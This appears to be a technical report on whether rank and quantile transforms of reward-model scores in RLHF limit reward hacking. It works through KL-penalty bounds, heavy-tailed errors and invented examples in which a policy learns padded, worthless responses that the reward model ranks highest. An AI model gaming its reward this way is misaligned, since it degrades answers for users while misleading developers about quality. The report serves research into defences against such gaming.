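# Whether rank and quantile transforms of reward scores resist reward hacking

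## Reward scores, reward hacking and the transforms in question

Developers of chat assistants commonly finish training the language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from their choices to score any response numerically, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses that score high. The score is only a proxy for quality, so with optimization it can keep rising while quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking.

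One proposed remedy for reward hacking keeps the scoring model unchanged but transforms its scores before they are used in training. A rank or quantile transform replaces each raw score with the response's position among other responses to the same prompt, so the top response gets the same reward however high its raw score is. Whether this helps depends on what is wrong with the raw score.

### Where the scores come from

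The scoring model, or reward model, usually starts life as a pretrained language model. Developers take off its output layer and put on a head that produces a single number, as Liu, Shi and Sun describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians. Annotators see two responses to one prompt and pick the better. Training then fits the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for rating competitors by the outcomes of paired contests:

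P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean even odds. A gap of 1 means 73% of annotators should prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 6.1 means 99.8% should.

This formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score on a prompt leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine where zero lies, and comparisons within prompts cannot determine how scores on one prompt relate to scores on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

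Gaps between scores are better supported, at least in theory. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves that with enough annotated comparisons the estimate converges on the true reward, up to an added constant, which doesn't affect the gaps. But reward models have little data on each response. In the public chatbot arena that the paper uses as a contrast, 130 language models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, and the network has to infer its score from features the response shares with others.

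The resulting error is largest where the gap is largest, so preference data determine extreme scores least precisely. In Sun and colleagues' bound, the error in a gap grows with 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of preference. An error of 0.001 in p moves the gap by 0.004 when p is near 0.5, but by roughly half a point when p is near 0.998.

The spacing between scores also depends on an assumption about annotators. The Bradley–Terry model follows if the differences between their errors of judgement have a logistic distribution, and Thurstone's model follows if the differences are Gaussian. Both models put the responses in the same order but space them differently. If annotators split 99.8 to 0.2 on one pair and 73 to 27 on another, the first gap is about 6 times the second under the logistic assumption and about 4.6 times under the Gaussian one. One comparison per response provides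 little evidence for choosing between the two models.

A reward model's ranking of responses is more reliable than its exact scores, but it is not all that reliable. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *InfAlign* that human raters often agree with one another on fewer than 77% of pairs in standard dialogue and summarization datasets. The larger model they used as a judge matched the human label on 76 to 78% of pairs. Some of that shortfall is noise in the labels, but some must come from responses ranked in the wrong order.

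### Optimization under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy: given a prompt x, it produces a response y with some probability π(y|x). Training looks for the policy that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is a fixed model, usually the one from before reinforcement learning began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy π has moved from it, and is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the new policy's responses. If the reference policy gives a certain response one time in a thousand and the new policy gives it every time, the divergence is log 1000, about 6.9. With β = 0.1, the penalty is then 0.69 points of reward. A smaller β reduces the penalty and so permits more optimization.

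Under a KL penalty, the size of a reward affects how far the policy moves, because the best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor exponential in r/β. Replacing scores with their ranks can therefore change the best policy, even though it preserves their order. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only get the order right, because any increasing transformation of the true reward leaves the results of optimization unchanged. That is correct for picking the best of several samples, but not for optimization under a KL penalty.

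The penalty is there because reward models are imperfect. Liu and colleagues explain that without it, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) says the penalty significantly eases reward hacking, but also restricts what the policy can reach and can make the final model worse. It penalizes a move towards better answers as much as an equally large move towards padding. These drawbacks have led to interest in repairing the reward instead.

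### Reward hacking, and what no transform can promise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy reward is hackable with respect to the true reward if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. In the typical case they describe, true reward rises with the proxy at first, then falls as the proxy keeps rising. In RLHF, the proxy score is the reward model's score. True quality is how good the response is by the intended standard, and experimenters estimate it with human raters or a separate, stronger judge.

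Padding is a common example of reward hacking. If the better answer in the annotated pairs was often the longer one, the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality. The policy then learns to restate the question, add needless caveats and repeat its conclusion, which raises its score without helping the reader. *AutoRule* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which rewarding a model for length alone led to performance comparable to that from a learned reward model. Such padding is an exploit, meaning a kind of response that scores higher than its true quality warrants.

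A theorem by Skalse and colleagues limits what any transform can achieve. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is always hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. A score converted into a quantile against a fixed reference policy is still a reward function, so the theorem applies to it too. But the definition is strict, because a proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, even if training would never go near those policies. How much hacking occurs in practice, and how much optimization it takes, remain open questions.

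### Quantile reward and in-group rank

The quantile reward compares a response with what the reference policy would have produced. Balashankar and colleagues, who call it the calibrated reward, define it as

C(x, y) = P(r(x, y) > r(x, z)) + ½ · P(r(x, y) = r(x, z)), with z drawn from π_ref

It is the probability that y gets a higher proxy score than a response from the reference policy, with ties counting half. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) counts ties in full, which makes no difference when scores are continuous. In that case, the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on this scale.

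Nobody can compute C exactly, so Balashankar and colleagues estimate it by sampling 100 responses per prompt from the reference policy before training and taking the fraction that a new response outscores. Their error bound puts the estimate within about 0.14 of the true value with 95% probability. Two responses that both outscore all 100 samples get an estimate of exactly 1, however far apart their raw scores are.

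The in-group rank uses a different comparison set, namely the responses that the current policy has just produced for the same prompt. It grew out of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that samples a group of responses and converts each raw score into a z-score by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, keep the method and swap the z-score for a rank. The best response in a group of G gets +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest sit at equal steps between:

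2 − (rank − 1) · 4/(G − 1)

Their reason is the one given above, that reward models learn which response is better more reliably than by how much.

Z-scores and sigmoid squashing, which passes the raw score through σ, also reduce the effect of outliers, but both keep some information about magnitude. The table below uses five responses to one prompt, with raw scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 7.0. In the quantile column, these five responses are also the reference sample, so each response ties with itself.

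| Raw score | z-score | Sigmoid | Quantile reward | In-group rank, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.63 | 0.55 | 0.1 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −0.52 | 0.62 | 0.3 | −1 |
| 0.6 | −0.48 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.36 | 0.71 | 0.7 | +1 |
| 7.0 | +1.99 | 1.00 | 0.9 | +2 |

The top response gets almost the same value as a z-score and as a rank. No z-score in a group of five can exceed 2, and the outlier is already close to that limit. The outlier mainly distorts the z-scores of the other four responses, which it squeezes together below zero. If the top score is lowered from 7.0 to 1.0, the z-score of the 0.9 response rises from −0.36 to +0.91. Training would then encourage a response that it previously discouraged, although the response itself is the same. Its rank is +1 in both cases. The limit on z-scores also rises with group size, to nearly 10 for a hundred responses, which fits the remark of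 Choi and colleagues that z-scores become more sensitive to outliers as groups grow.

The sigmoid has a fixed ceiling of 1, but its output depends on the zero point of the scores, which the Bradley–Terry model does not determine. Subtracting 5 from all five scores lowers the 0.9 response's output from 0.71 to 0.02, while the 7.0 response still gets 0.88. Ranks and quantiles do not change under this or any other shift that preserves the order of the scores.

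Ranks can also exaggerate small differences in reward. The responses at 0.5 and 0.6 end up a full step apart, as far as those at 0.9 and 7.0, even though a gap of 0.1 corresponds to a preference of only 52.5%, barely better than chance. Choi and colleagues present the amplification of "small but reliable ordinal differences" as a strength of their method, but there is little reason to assume that a difference this small is reliable.

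### Is the 7.0 response the best answer or an exploit?

This report examines the claim, made by Balashankar and colleagues for their calibrated reward, that converting scores into quantiles or ranks reduces reward hacking because an extreme score then earns no more than any other top score. The counterargument is that the conversion preserves the reward model's order, so an exploit at the top of that order still receives the highest reward. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on reward models for machine translation, gives the counterargument some support, because GRPO already trains on relative standing within the group and any inversion in the ranking therefore pushes the policy the wrong way.

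Which of the two applies to the example depends on how good the 7.0 response really is. Suppose first that it is the best of the five, but only slightly better than the 0.9 response, and deserves perhaps 1.1. The reward model has then made a size error, because the score is too high but the order is correct. Training on raw scores would push the policy strongly toward responses like this one. With ranks, the response gets +2, the same value it would get if the reward model were perfect.

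Now suppose the response is all padding and a careful reader would rank it last. The reward model has then made an ordering error by placing a worse response above better ones. Correct ranks would give the padded response −2 and the 0.9 response +2. The transform instead gives the padded response +2 and puts each of the other four responses one step too low. The ranks would be the same if the reward model had scored the padded response at 0.95, which would not be an outlier.

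The padded response is ranked too high, and its score is also too large, since 7.0 overstates its worth by far more than 0.95 would. The transform removes that excess but leaves the ranking wrong, so it can weaken the incentive to exploit the reward model without correcting the incentive's direction. The five scores are identical in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires someone who reads the response, or a judge with different blind spots from the reward model's.

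## Why a ceiling on reward limits rare exploits

A quantile or rank transform removes the excess from the padded response's score of 7.0 but still ranks the response too high. How much the transform helps depends on how training converts reward into probability, and this conversion is exponential under a KL penalty.

### From reward to probability

Suppose a policy has reached the best possible trade-off between reward and KL penalty, and move a sliver of probability from response A to response B. Per unit of probability moved, the average reward changes by r(B) − r(A). The penalty changes by β times the difference between log(π(B)/π_ref(B)) and log(π(A)/π_ref(A)). The two changes must cancel, because otherwise a move in one direction or the other would improve the trade-off. So the quantity r − β · log(π/π_ref) has the same value for every response, and solving for π gives

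π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The normalizer Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, and it makes the probabilities sum to 1. Balashankar and colleagues make this argument formally with Lagrange multipliers. With β = 0.1, an extra 0.1 points of reward multiplies a response's probability by about 2.7 relative to the others, and an extra point multiplies it by about 22,000.

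A few extreme responses can account for nearly all of Z when raw scores are used. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if raw scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 0.1, estimating Z with reasonable precision would take about 10^40 sampled responses. The optimal policy's average score is then ten standard deviations above the reference policy's, and annotators are very unlikely to have compared any responses with scores that high.

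The quantile reward spreads the reference policy's responses evenly between 0 and 1, which turns Z into a simple integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

This normalizer is the central result of Matrenok and colleagues, and a bound follows from it directly. No response can earn more than 1, so

π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(1/β) / Z = 1 / (β(1 − exp(−1/β)))

For the values of β that developers use, the term in the last bracket is almost exactly 1, so the bound is about 1/β. At β = 0.1, no response becomes more than about 10 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and at β = 0.01 the limit is about 100 times.

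The bound is this low because many ordinary responses score near the top of the quantile scale. A share β of the reference policy's responses always has a quantile reward within β of the maximum, and each of them gets at least 37% of the top response's exponential weight. At β = 0.1, a tenth of ordinary responses therefore get at least 37% of the weight that an exploit can get, however high its raw score. Keeping a reward between 0 and 1 does not by itself guarantee this. If every ordinary response earned 0 and only the exploit earned 1, the exploit could become up to 22,000 times as likely as under the reference policy at the same β.

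The bound still allows substantial ordinary optimization. A policy's average quantile reward equals its win rate, which is how often one of its responses outscores one from the reference policy. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the win rate of the optimal policy as ((c − 1)e^c + 1) / (c(e^c − 1)), where c corresponds to 1/β. At β = 0.1 that is 90%. However, this win rate is measured on the proxy score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-n selection, which yields nearly the same policy, is optimal by a win-rate criterion and still susceptible to reward hacking.

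### An exploit that appears once in a million responses

The following calculation, which is not from any of these papers, illustrates how much the bound can matter. Suppose the raw scores of ordinary responses to a prompt are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the reference policy also produces exploits with a total probability of one in a million. The quantile transform barely changes the ordinary scores because they are already uniform, so any difference in outcome between raw and transformed scores comes from the exploits. The table gives the share of the optimal policy's responses that are exploits, at β = 0.1.

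| Raw score of the exploits | Share with raw reward | Share with quantile reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 1.5 | 0.15% | 0.001% |
| 2.0 | 18% | 0.001% |
| 2.5 | 97% | 0.001% |
| 3.0 | 99.98% | 0.001% |

As the exploits' score rises from 1.5 to 2.5, their share of responses grows from negligible to dominant with raw rewards, but only from one in a million to one in 100,000 with quantile rewards, where it stays.

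The size of the penalty explains the contrast. A policy that produces only these exploits has a KL divergence of log(1,000,000), or 13.8, which gives a penalty of 1.38 points. If the exploits score 3, the policy's net score is 1.62. The best policy without them scores 0.90 and has a penalty of 0.13, for a net score of 0.77, so switching to the exploits adds 0.85 points. Under the quantile reward, the exploit-only policy scores 1 before the penalty and −0.38 after it, which is below the 0.5 that the reference policy scores without any training.

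The bound limits rare excellent responses as much as rare exploits. If the one-in-a-million response were a brilliant proof and deserved its 3, the quantile reward would still make it only ten times as likely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of a stock-trading agent whose true result depends on a few huge gains and losses. Clipping the agent's rewards would remove its incentive to take those gains and losses into account. This loss is easier to accept for a chat assistant, because preference data provide so little information about the exact size of extreme scores.

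### When errors have no upper limit

The main theorem of Kwa and colleagues concerns scores that have no maximum. They treat the proxy score as true quality plus an error, and ask whether a KL penalty can keep the error from dominating the score. The answer depends on whether the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns behave this way, whereas a normal distribution has a light tail. If the reference policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

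The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a threshold t and raising the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, where c is the desired gain in average score. It scales down the probability of all other responses slightly to make room. The favoured responses each score more than t, so together they add roughly (c/t) · t = c to the average. The divergence is about (c/t) · log((c/t)/q), where q is the probability that a reference response scores above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises, while the gain stays at roughly c.

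The divergence needed for a given gain in reward can shrink as the threshold t rises. Suppose the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and the goal is to raise the average reward by 10 points. With t at 1,000, the new policy must produce a response above the threshold once in 100 attempts, for a divergence of about 0.15. With t at 1,000,000, once in 100,000 attempts is enough, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. A user would almost never see the exploit at that rate, even though it would supply the entire gain in reward.

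A second theorem in the paper shows that a tiny divergence from the reference policy can change the average of a light-tailed quantity only slightly. If true quality is light-tailed, it therefore hardly improves. The paper's title refers to this outcome, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

With a ceiling on reward, the proof fails at the step that multiplies c/t by t. Under a quantile reward, responses above the threshold receive at most 1, so moving c/t of probability to them raises the average reward by at most c/t, which approaches zero as t grows. In the numerical case, shifting one response in 100,000 raises the average quantile reward by about 0.000005. More generally, by Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the average of any reward between 0 and 1 can rise by at most √(KL/2), so a policy with almost no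 divergence cannot have a much higher average reward.

The ceiling has to apply to each response separately. Kwa and colleagues also consider a variant that passes the policy's average reward through a bounded function such as the sigmoid. A few enormous scores can still push that average to the flat part of the curve. Beyond that point, the policy gains most by reducing its divergence from the starting policy, so near-optimal policies end up with about the same quality as the starting policy.

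Real reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues had Llama 7B-chat generate 16,000 short responses and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores looked roughly normal. They then searched for token sequences with exceptionally high scores, but the ones they found were too improbable under the language model to be useful as exploits. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.026 at a KL divergence of 13.35. At β = 0.1, such a sequence would have to outscore ordinary responses by about 134 points for the added reward to exceed the KL penalty. The penalty was therefore enough to discourage the exploit, and a ceiling on reward would not have helped further.

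But that search started from strings of tokens, and fluent padding is far more probable than gibberish. The paper doesn't rule out heavier tails elsewhere in the space of responses. The one-in-a-million example also doesn't depend on a heavy tail, only on a reward gap between the exploit and ordinary responses that is large compared with β. It is therefore a better argument for the transform than heavy tails are, at least for reward models like the ones tested.

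The ceiling prevents a policy from gaining unlimited reward while barely diverging from the reference policy, but high-scoring responses can still be bad. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also proves a result about keeping only the responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the remaining responses falls back to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. This selection uses only the order of scores, so converting them to quantiles changes nothing. A quantile-reward policy with a very small β draws nearly all its responses from the same top slice, so its quality should fall back in the same way.

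### Above the highest sampled score

In practice, the ceiling is the highest raw score among the K reference responses sampled for the prompt, and any response that scores above it earns a reward of 1.

A ceiling on reward blocks one way of gaming it. Kwa and colleagues describe a toy model in which a policy can vary the quality of its responses, how often it hacks the reward and how severe each hack is. If divergence must stay constant, the policy can still raise its raw reward by making its hacks more severe without making them more frequent, and it can even give up some quality to do so. With sampled quantiles, extra severity adds no reward once the exploit beats all K samples.

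Sampling creates a second limit on how much probability a response can gain. Suppose a share m of the reference policy's responses beats all K samples. These responses all earn a reward of 1, so a policy that optimizes the sampled reward exactly multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. That factor is at most 1/m, because probabilities can't add up to more than 1. On average, m is 1/(K + 1). Balashankar and colleagues use 100 samples, which makes m about 1% on average. For their values of β, from 0.01 to 0.09, the 1/β bound is usually tighter than the sampling limit or close to it. Matrenok and colleagues use only one or three samples for chat, with β as low as 0.0003. At that lowest value, 1/β is above 3,000, while the sampling limit is usually in single digits.

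The same ceiling also hides real improvements. With a single reference sample, any response that beats the sample earns full reward, so training does not favor a superb response over one that is only slightly better than the sample. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that quantiles become less informative once the trained model is far better than the reference policy.

### Functions applied on top of the quantile

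Both groups allow an increasing function f to reshape the quantile u. The reward becomes f(u), and the normalizer becomes the integral of exp(f(u)/β) over u from 0 to 1. Every such reward depends only on the order of responses, but the protection varies greatly with f. The next table applies this formula to exploits that fill the top millionth of the quantile scale, again at β = 0.1.

| Reward for quantile u | Largest factor by which a response can gain probability | Share of exploits in the optimal policy |
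|---|---|---|
| √u | 5.6 | 0.0006% |
| u | 10 | 0.001% |
| log u | 11 | 0.0011% |
| e^(10u) | about 2.2 million | 89% |
| inverse-normal function of u | no limit | over 99.99% |

The logarithm gives a bound of exactly 1/β + 1, and the resulting policy is the same as best-of-n selection with n = 1/β + 1. For example, best-of-11 draws eleven responses and keeps one, so it returns any given response at most eleven times as often as a single draw would.

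Steep exponential transforms restore the advantage of the very highest-scoring responses. Balashankar and colleagues introduce them for models whose users will sample several responses and keep the best, because only the highest quantiles matter in that setting. For small β, the bound is roughly the slope of f at u = 1 divided by β, and the slope of e^(10u) there is about 220,000. Matrenok and colleagues advise scaling β in proportion to this slope when changing f, which brings the bound back down. A developer who keeps the old β loses nearly all the protection.

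The inverse-normal function maps quantiles back to a bell curve, sending 0.5 to 0, 0.977 to about 2, and values close to 1 towards infinity. Matrenok and colleagues include it as a way to recover a normally distributed reward, and its normalizer, exp(1/(2β²)), is finite. But the reward has no maximum, so there is no limit on the factor by which a response's probability can increase. Using ranks therefore doesn't protect against a rare exploit by itself. The protection comes from a reward that levels off, with many ordinary responses scoring just below the maximum.

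### What the bound assumes

The bound holds at the exact optimum, which training only approximates. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.01 only the top 5% of the reference policy's responses should gain probability, and at β = 0.001 only the top 1%. Training on the reference policy's responses therefore mostly lowers probabilities, and how the network generalizes determines where the freed probability goes. With small β, they saw models improve quickly and then deteriorate sharply, and they think uncontrolled shifts of this kind are the likely cause. An exploit could gain probability in the same way, even though the objective gives it no special advantage.

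The bound also depends on a KL penalty and a fixed reference policy. Without the penalty, β is zero and the bound disappears. If developers replace the reference policy with the latest model after each round, an exploit can gain another factor of 1/β each time.

Finally, the exploit must be rare compared with β. The comparison uses the combined probability of all versions of the exploit on a given prompt, since an exploit that is uncommon overall may be frequent on certain prompts. At β = 0.01, exploits that fill the top 0.01% of the quantile scale make up about 1% of the optimal policy's responses, while exploits that fill the top 1% make up 63%.

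## Why errors of order survive the transform

A ceiling on reward limits an exploit only while the exploit is rare compared with β, and it doesn't change where the reward model ranks the exploit. The strongest theoretical argument against the transform starts from these two points.

### Only the order counts

If m is a strictly increasing function, then m(r(x, y)) exceeds m(r(x, z)) exactly when r(x, y) exceeds r(x, z), and the transformed scores tie exactly when the original ones do. Replacing every score r with m(r) therefore leaves both probabilities in the definition of C(x, y) unchanged.

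Balashankar and colleagues prove a lemma that quantile rewards don't change when an increasing function is applied to the reward model's scores. They regard this as an advantage, because a reward model that captures people's relative preferences yields the right quantile reward even if it spaces its scores badly. But the lemma also applies to a reward model that has the order wrong. If a developer compresses the top of the score scale or recalibrates the scores with an increasing curve, the quantile rewards stay the same, and so does the optimal policy, including any exploits it uses.

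The usual training curves wouldn't reveal errors of order. Balashankar and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's KL divergence and its win rate on the proxy score depend only on β and any function applied on top of the quantile, not on the reward model. In theory, then, a perfect reward model and one that ranks padding first produce the same KL divergence and win rate.

### The quality curve

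Let g(u) be the average true quality of reference responses whose proxy score lies at quantile u. If the reward model orders responses correctly, g(u) rises all the way from u = 0 to u = 1. Where g(u) falls, the reward model ranks worse responses above better ones.

The optimal policy multiplies the probability of every response at quantile u by the same factor, exp(u/β)/Z. The mix of responses at that quantile therefore stays as it was under the reference policy, and so does their average quality. Training changes only how often the policy produces responses from each quantile, which gives

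average true quality = ∫₀¹ g(u) · exp(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives nearly the same formula but assumes that responses of equal true quality always get equal proxy scores. The quality curve also allows for noise by averaging over it.

The exponential weights make the top of the curve matter far more than the rest. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of the quantile scale has 63% of the weight and the bottom half has less than 1%. At β = 0.01, the top twentieth has 99%.

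Differentiating the formula shows that, as 1/β rises, average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quantile and true quality among the current policy's responses. Further optimization therefore raises quality while the covariance is positive, meaning that higher-ranked responses are still better on the whole, and lowers it once the covariance turns negative.

If g never decreases, the covariance can't be negative, so quality can't fall however small β becomes. The same argument holds for raw scores, as long as an optimal policy exists, because a raw score is itself an increasing function of the quantile. So with or without the transform, quality at the exact optimum for a given prompt can fall only if there is an ordering error. The transform's main theoretical benefit is therefore to limit how much probability a misranked response can gain. Errors in the size of scores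 can still do harm in practice, because training one network on many prompts may lower quality on one prompt to raise reward on another whose scores are inflated.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a proxy reasonable if it correlates with true reward under the starting policy, and defines reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with lower true reward than at the start. The paper reports this pattern in traffic control, pandemic mitigation, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. In each setting, the proxy correlated with true reward under the starting policy, but the correlation broke down under optimization.

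### When padding fills the top twentieth

Suppose one reference response in twenty is worthless padding, and the reward model ranks all the padding highest but orders the other responses correctly. Then g(u) = u up to u = 0.95, and g(u) = 0 above that. The figures below come from applying the formula to this invented case, not from an experiment.

| β | Win rate on proxy score | Share of padded responses | Average true quality |
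|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 50% | 5% | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 16% | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 81% | 22% | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 39% | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 63% | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 99% | 0.006 |

With a perfect reward model, true quality would match the second column, reaching 0.90 at β = 0.1 and 0.99 at β = 0.01. With padding ranked at the top, true quality peaks at about 0.59 and drops below its untrained level once β is under about 0.075. The correlation between quantile and true quality is 0.73 among the reference policy's responses, which would make this reward model look like a good proxy, but it is −0.47 among responses from the policy trained at β = 0.1.

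The third column follows from integrating the exponential weights over the top fraction p of the quantile scale, where the exploits lie:

share of exploits = (1 − exp(−p/β)) / (1 − exp(−1/β))

The exploits' raw scores don't appear in the formula, and the denominator is close to 1 for any small β, so the exploits' share of responses depends almost entirely on the ratio of p to β. If p is much smaller than β, the share is about p/β, which matches the 1/β bound. Exploits make up half of all responses when p is about 0.7β, and 95% when p is 3β.

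Exploits that rank high but not first do less damage. If the padded answers instead fall between the 0.90 and 0.95 quantiles, with good answers above them, their share of the policy's output never exceeds about a quarter at any β. At β = 0.01 it is below 1%, because the policy draws almost everything from the good answers ranked higher. Heavier optimization therefore reduces this error, though it worsens errors at the very top of the ranking.

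How far quality falls also depends on where the misranked responses belong in the true order. Zhang and colleagues calculate what happens when a reward model reverses the order of the best responses and ranks the others correctly. Performance looks acceptable at a small KL divergence and declines as the divergence grows. By their formula, it levels off at the quality of the worst response in the reversed group, which is 0.9 if the top tenth is reversed and 0.5 if the top half is. Padding drives quality to zero because padded responses are at the bottom of the true order.

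### What a very high score tells you

The padding example assumes that bad responses score highest. Heavy-tailed errors can corrupt the top of the ranking without that assumption. If these errors are independent of quality, the selection theorem of Kwa and colleagues applies, and the very highest-scoring responses are no better on average than ordinary ones.

Suppose half the responses are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of −1. Each response's score is its quality plus an independent error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of 1 or more. To score above 3, a good response needs an error above 2, which has a probability of 1/8, and a bad one needs an error above 4, which has a probability of 1/64. Good responses therefore make up 89% of those above 3. To score above 100, a good response needs an error above 99 and a bad one needs an error above 101. These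 are almost equally likely, so only 51.5% of the responses above 100 are good. Because a score that high is nearly all error, it is almost unrelated to quality. If the errors were normally distributed, the share of good responses would keep rising with the score, because each additional point of error would be much less likely than the one before.

Ranking keeps the same responses at the top, so the quality curve g rises and then falls back to the overall average as u approaches 1. In this example, though, the decline sets in slowly. Under a quantile reward, roughly 90% of the policy's responses are good at β = 0.1, 80% at β = 0.01 and 67% at β = 0.001, compared with 50% before training. With errors like these, raw scores have no optimal policy. Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of quality are therefore a weak objection to the transform at ordinary values of β.

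Other assumptions make the highest scores unreliable much sooner. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, take true quality to be uniform between 0 and 1 and the error to follow a power law. As selection narrows to the highest scores, average quality rises, drops sharply and returns to its starting level. They estimate that selection can become counterproductive once the share of candidates kept falls below √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true quality over all candidates. With a correlation of 0.9, that threshold is about half the candidates. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

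All these results assume that a response's error is unrelated to its quality, and Kwa and colleagues concede that real reward models seem to violate this assumption. Padded responses, for example, are bad and have the largest errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and construct a case in which worse responses tend to have larger heavy-tailed errors. The average quality of the highest-scoring responses then falls to the lowest possible value, well below that of ordinary responses.

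If errors depend on quality, choosing the highest-scoring answer can fail even without heavy tails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats this choice as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. It shows that if both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, and the scores of wrong answers vary more, a wrong answer almost certainly wins once there are enough candidates, even if right answers score higher on average.

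Suppose, for example, that half the answers are right. Right answers have scores with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A right answer then outscores a wrong one 71% of the time. The share of answers that are right is 69% near the 84th percentile of scores, 50% at the 99.2nd, and 7% at the 99.99th. A policy optimized on the quantile reward would be right about 63% of the time at β = 0.1 and 46% at β = 0.01, which is worse than the 50% it would get with no training. This case is more worrying for the transform because the harm requires no separate class of exploits and no extreme scores, and it appears within the range of β that Balashankar and colleagues use.

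### Is the order reliable where it matters?

Choi and colleagues use ranks because they consider order the part of a reward model most worth trusting, and for typical pairs of responses this reason is sound. But accuracy on typical pairs is weak evidence of accuracy in the top percentile, where a policy with a small β ends up.

The reward model in the padding example orders about 90% of pairs correctly, and its only errors are in pairs of one padded and one ordinary response. Yet true quality is 0.33 at β = 0.05. A reward model that places the best tenth of responses correctly at the top and shuffles the rest at random orders only about 60% of pairs correctly, but the same formula gives an average quality of 0.90 at the same β.

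Zhang and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their own curves, which show that performance comes close to the optimum at a moderate KL divergence when the best 10% of responses are ranked correctly, even if the rest are misgraded. This partly helps defenders of the transforms, since a reward model can be poor overall and still be safe to rank by. It also means that good overall accuracy is no evidence of safety.

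*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that a reward model's ranking accuracy often correlates poorly with a language model's performance after RLHF, and attributes this partly to counting every misordered pair as equally harmful. In its experiments, weighting the pairs by their likely harm usually improved the correlation for Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, though the correlation could still be weak. Accuracy also depends on which model's responses are compared. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks use a fixed collection of responses, while in training the reward model scores only what the current policy produces, so benchmark accuracy may be misleading.

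The order is probably also worse at the top than elsewhere, because annotators hardly ever compare two top responses. If both responses in a pair come from the reference policy, the chance that both are in its top 1% is one in 10,000. The helpfulness data that Balashankar and colleagues used for training had 44,000 pairs, so we would expect about four such comparisons. The reward model therefore has to infer the order of the best responses from what it learned about ordinary ones. A feature such as length may indicate quality among ordinary responses but padding among the top scorers.

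*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes such a response. It was long, worked through several steps of mathematics, gave the wrong answer and ignored the required format, yet the reward model placed it at the 99.8th percentile of all scored responses. That percentile is across all prompts, but a response at the same percentile among answers to its own prompt would get a quantile reward of 0.998. One case isn't enough to tell how common such errors are, but it shows that a remedy would have to change which response comes first, which a quantile transform can't do. The paper's method can, because it adds a second score for how unfamiliar a response looks compared with the training data. Here, that score counted against the wrong answer and in favour of a correct one that the reward model had ranked lower.

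## What changes when responses are ranked against the current policy

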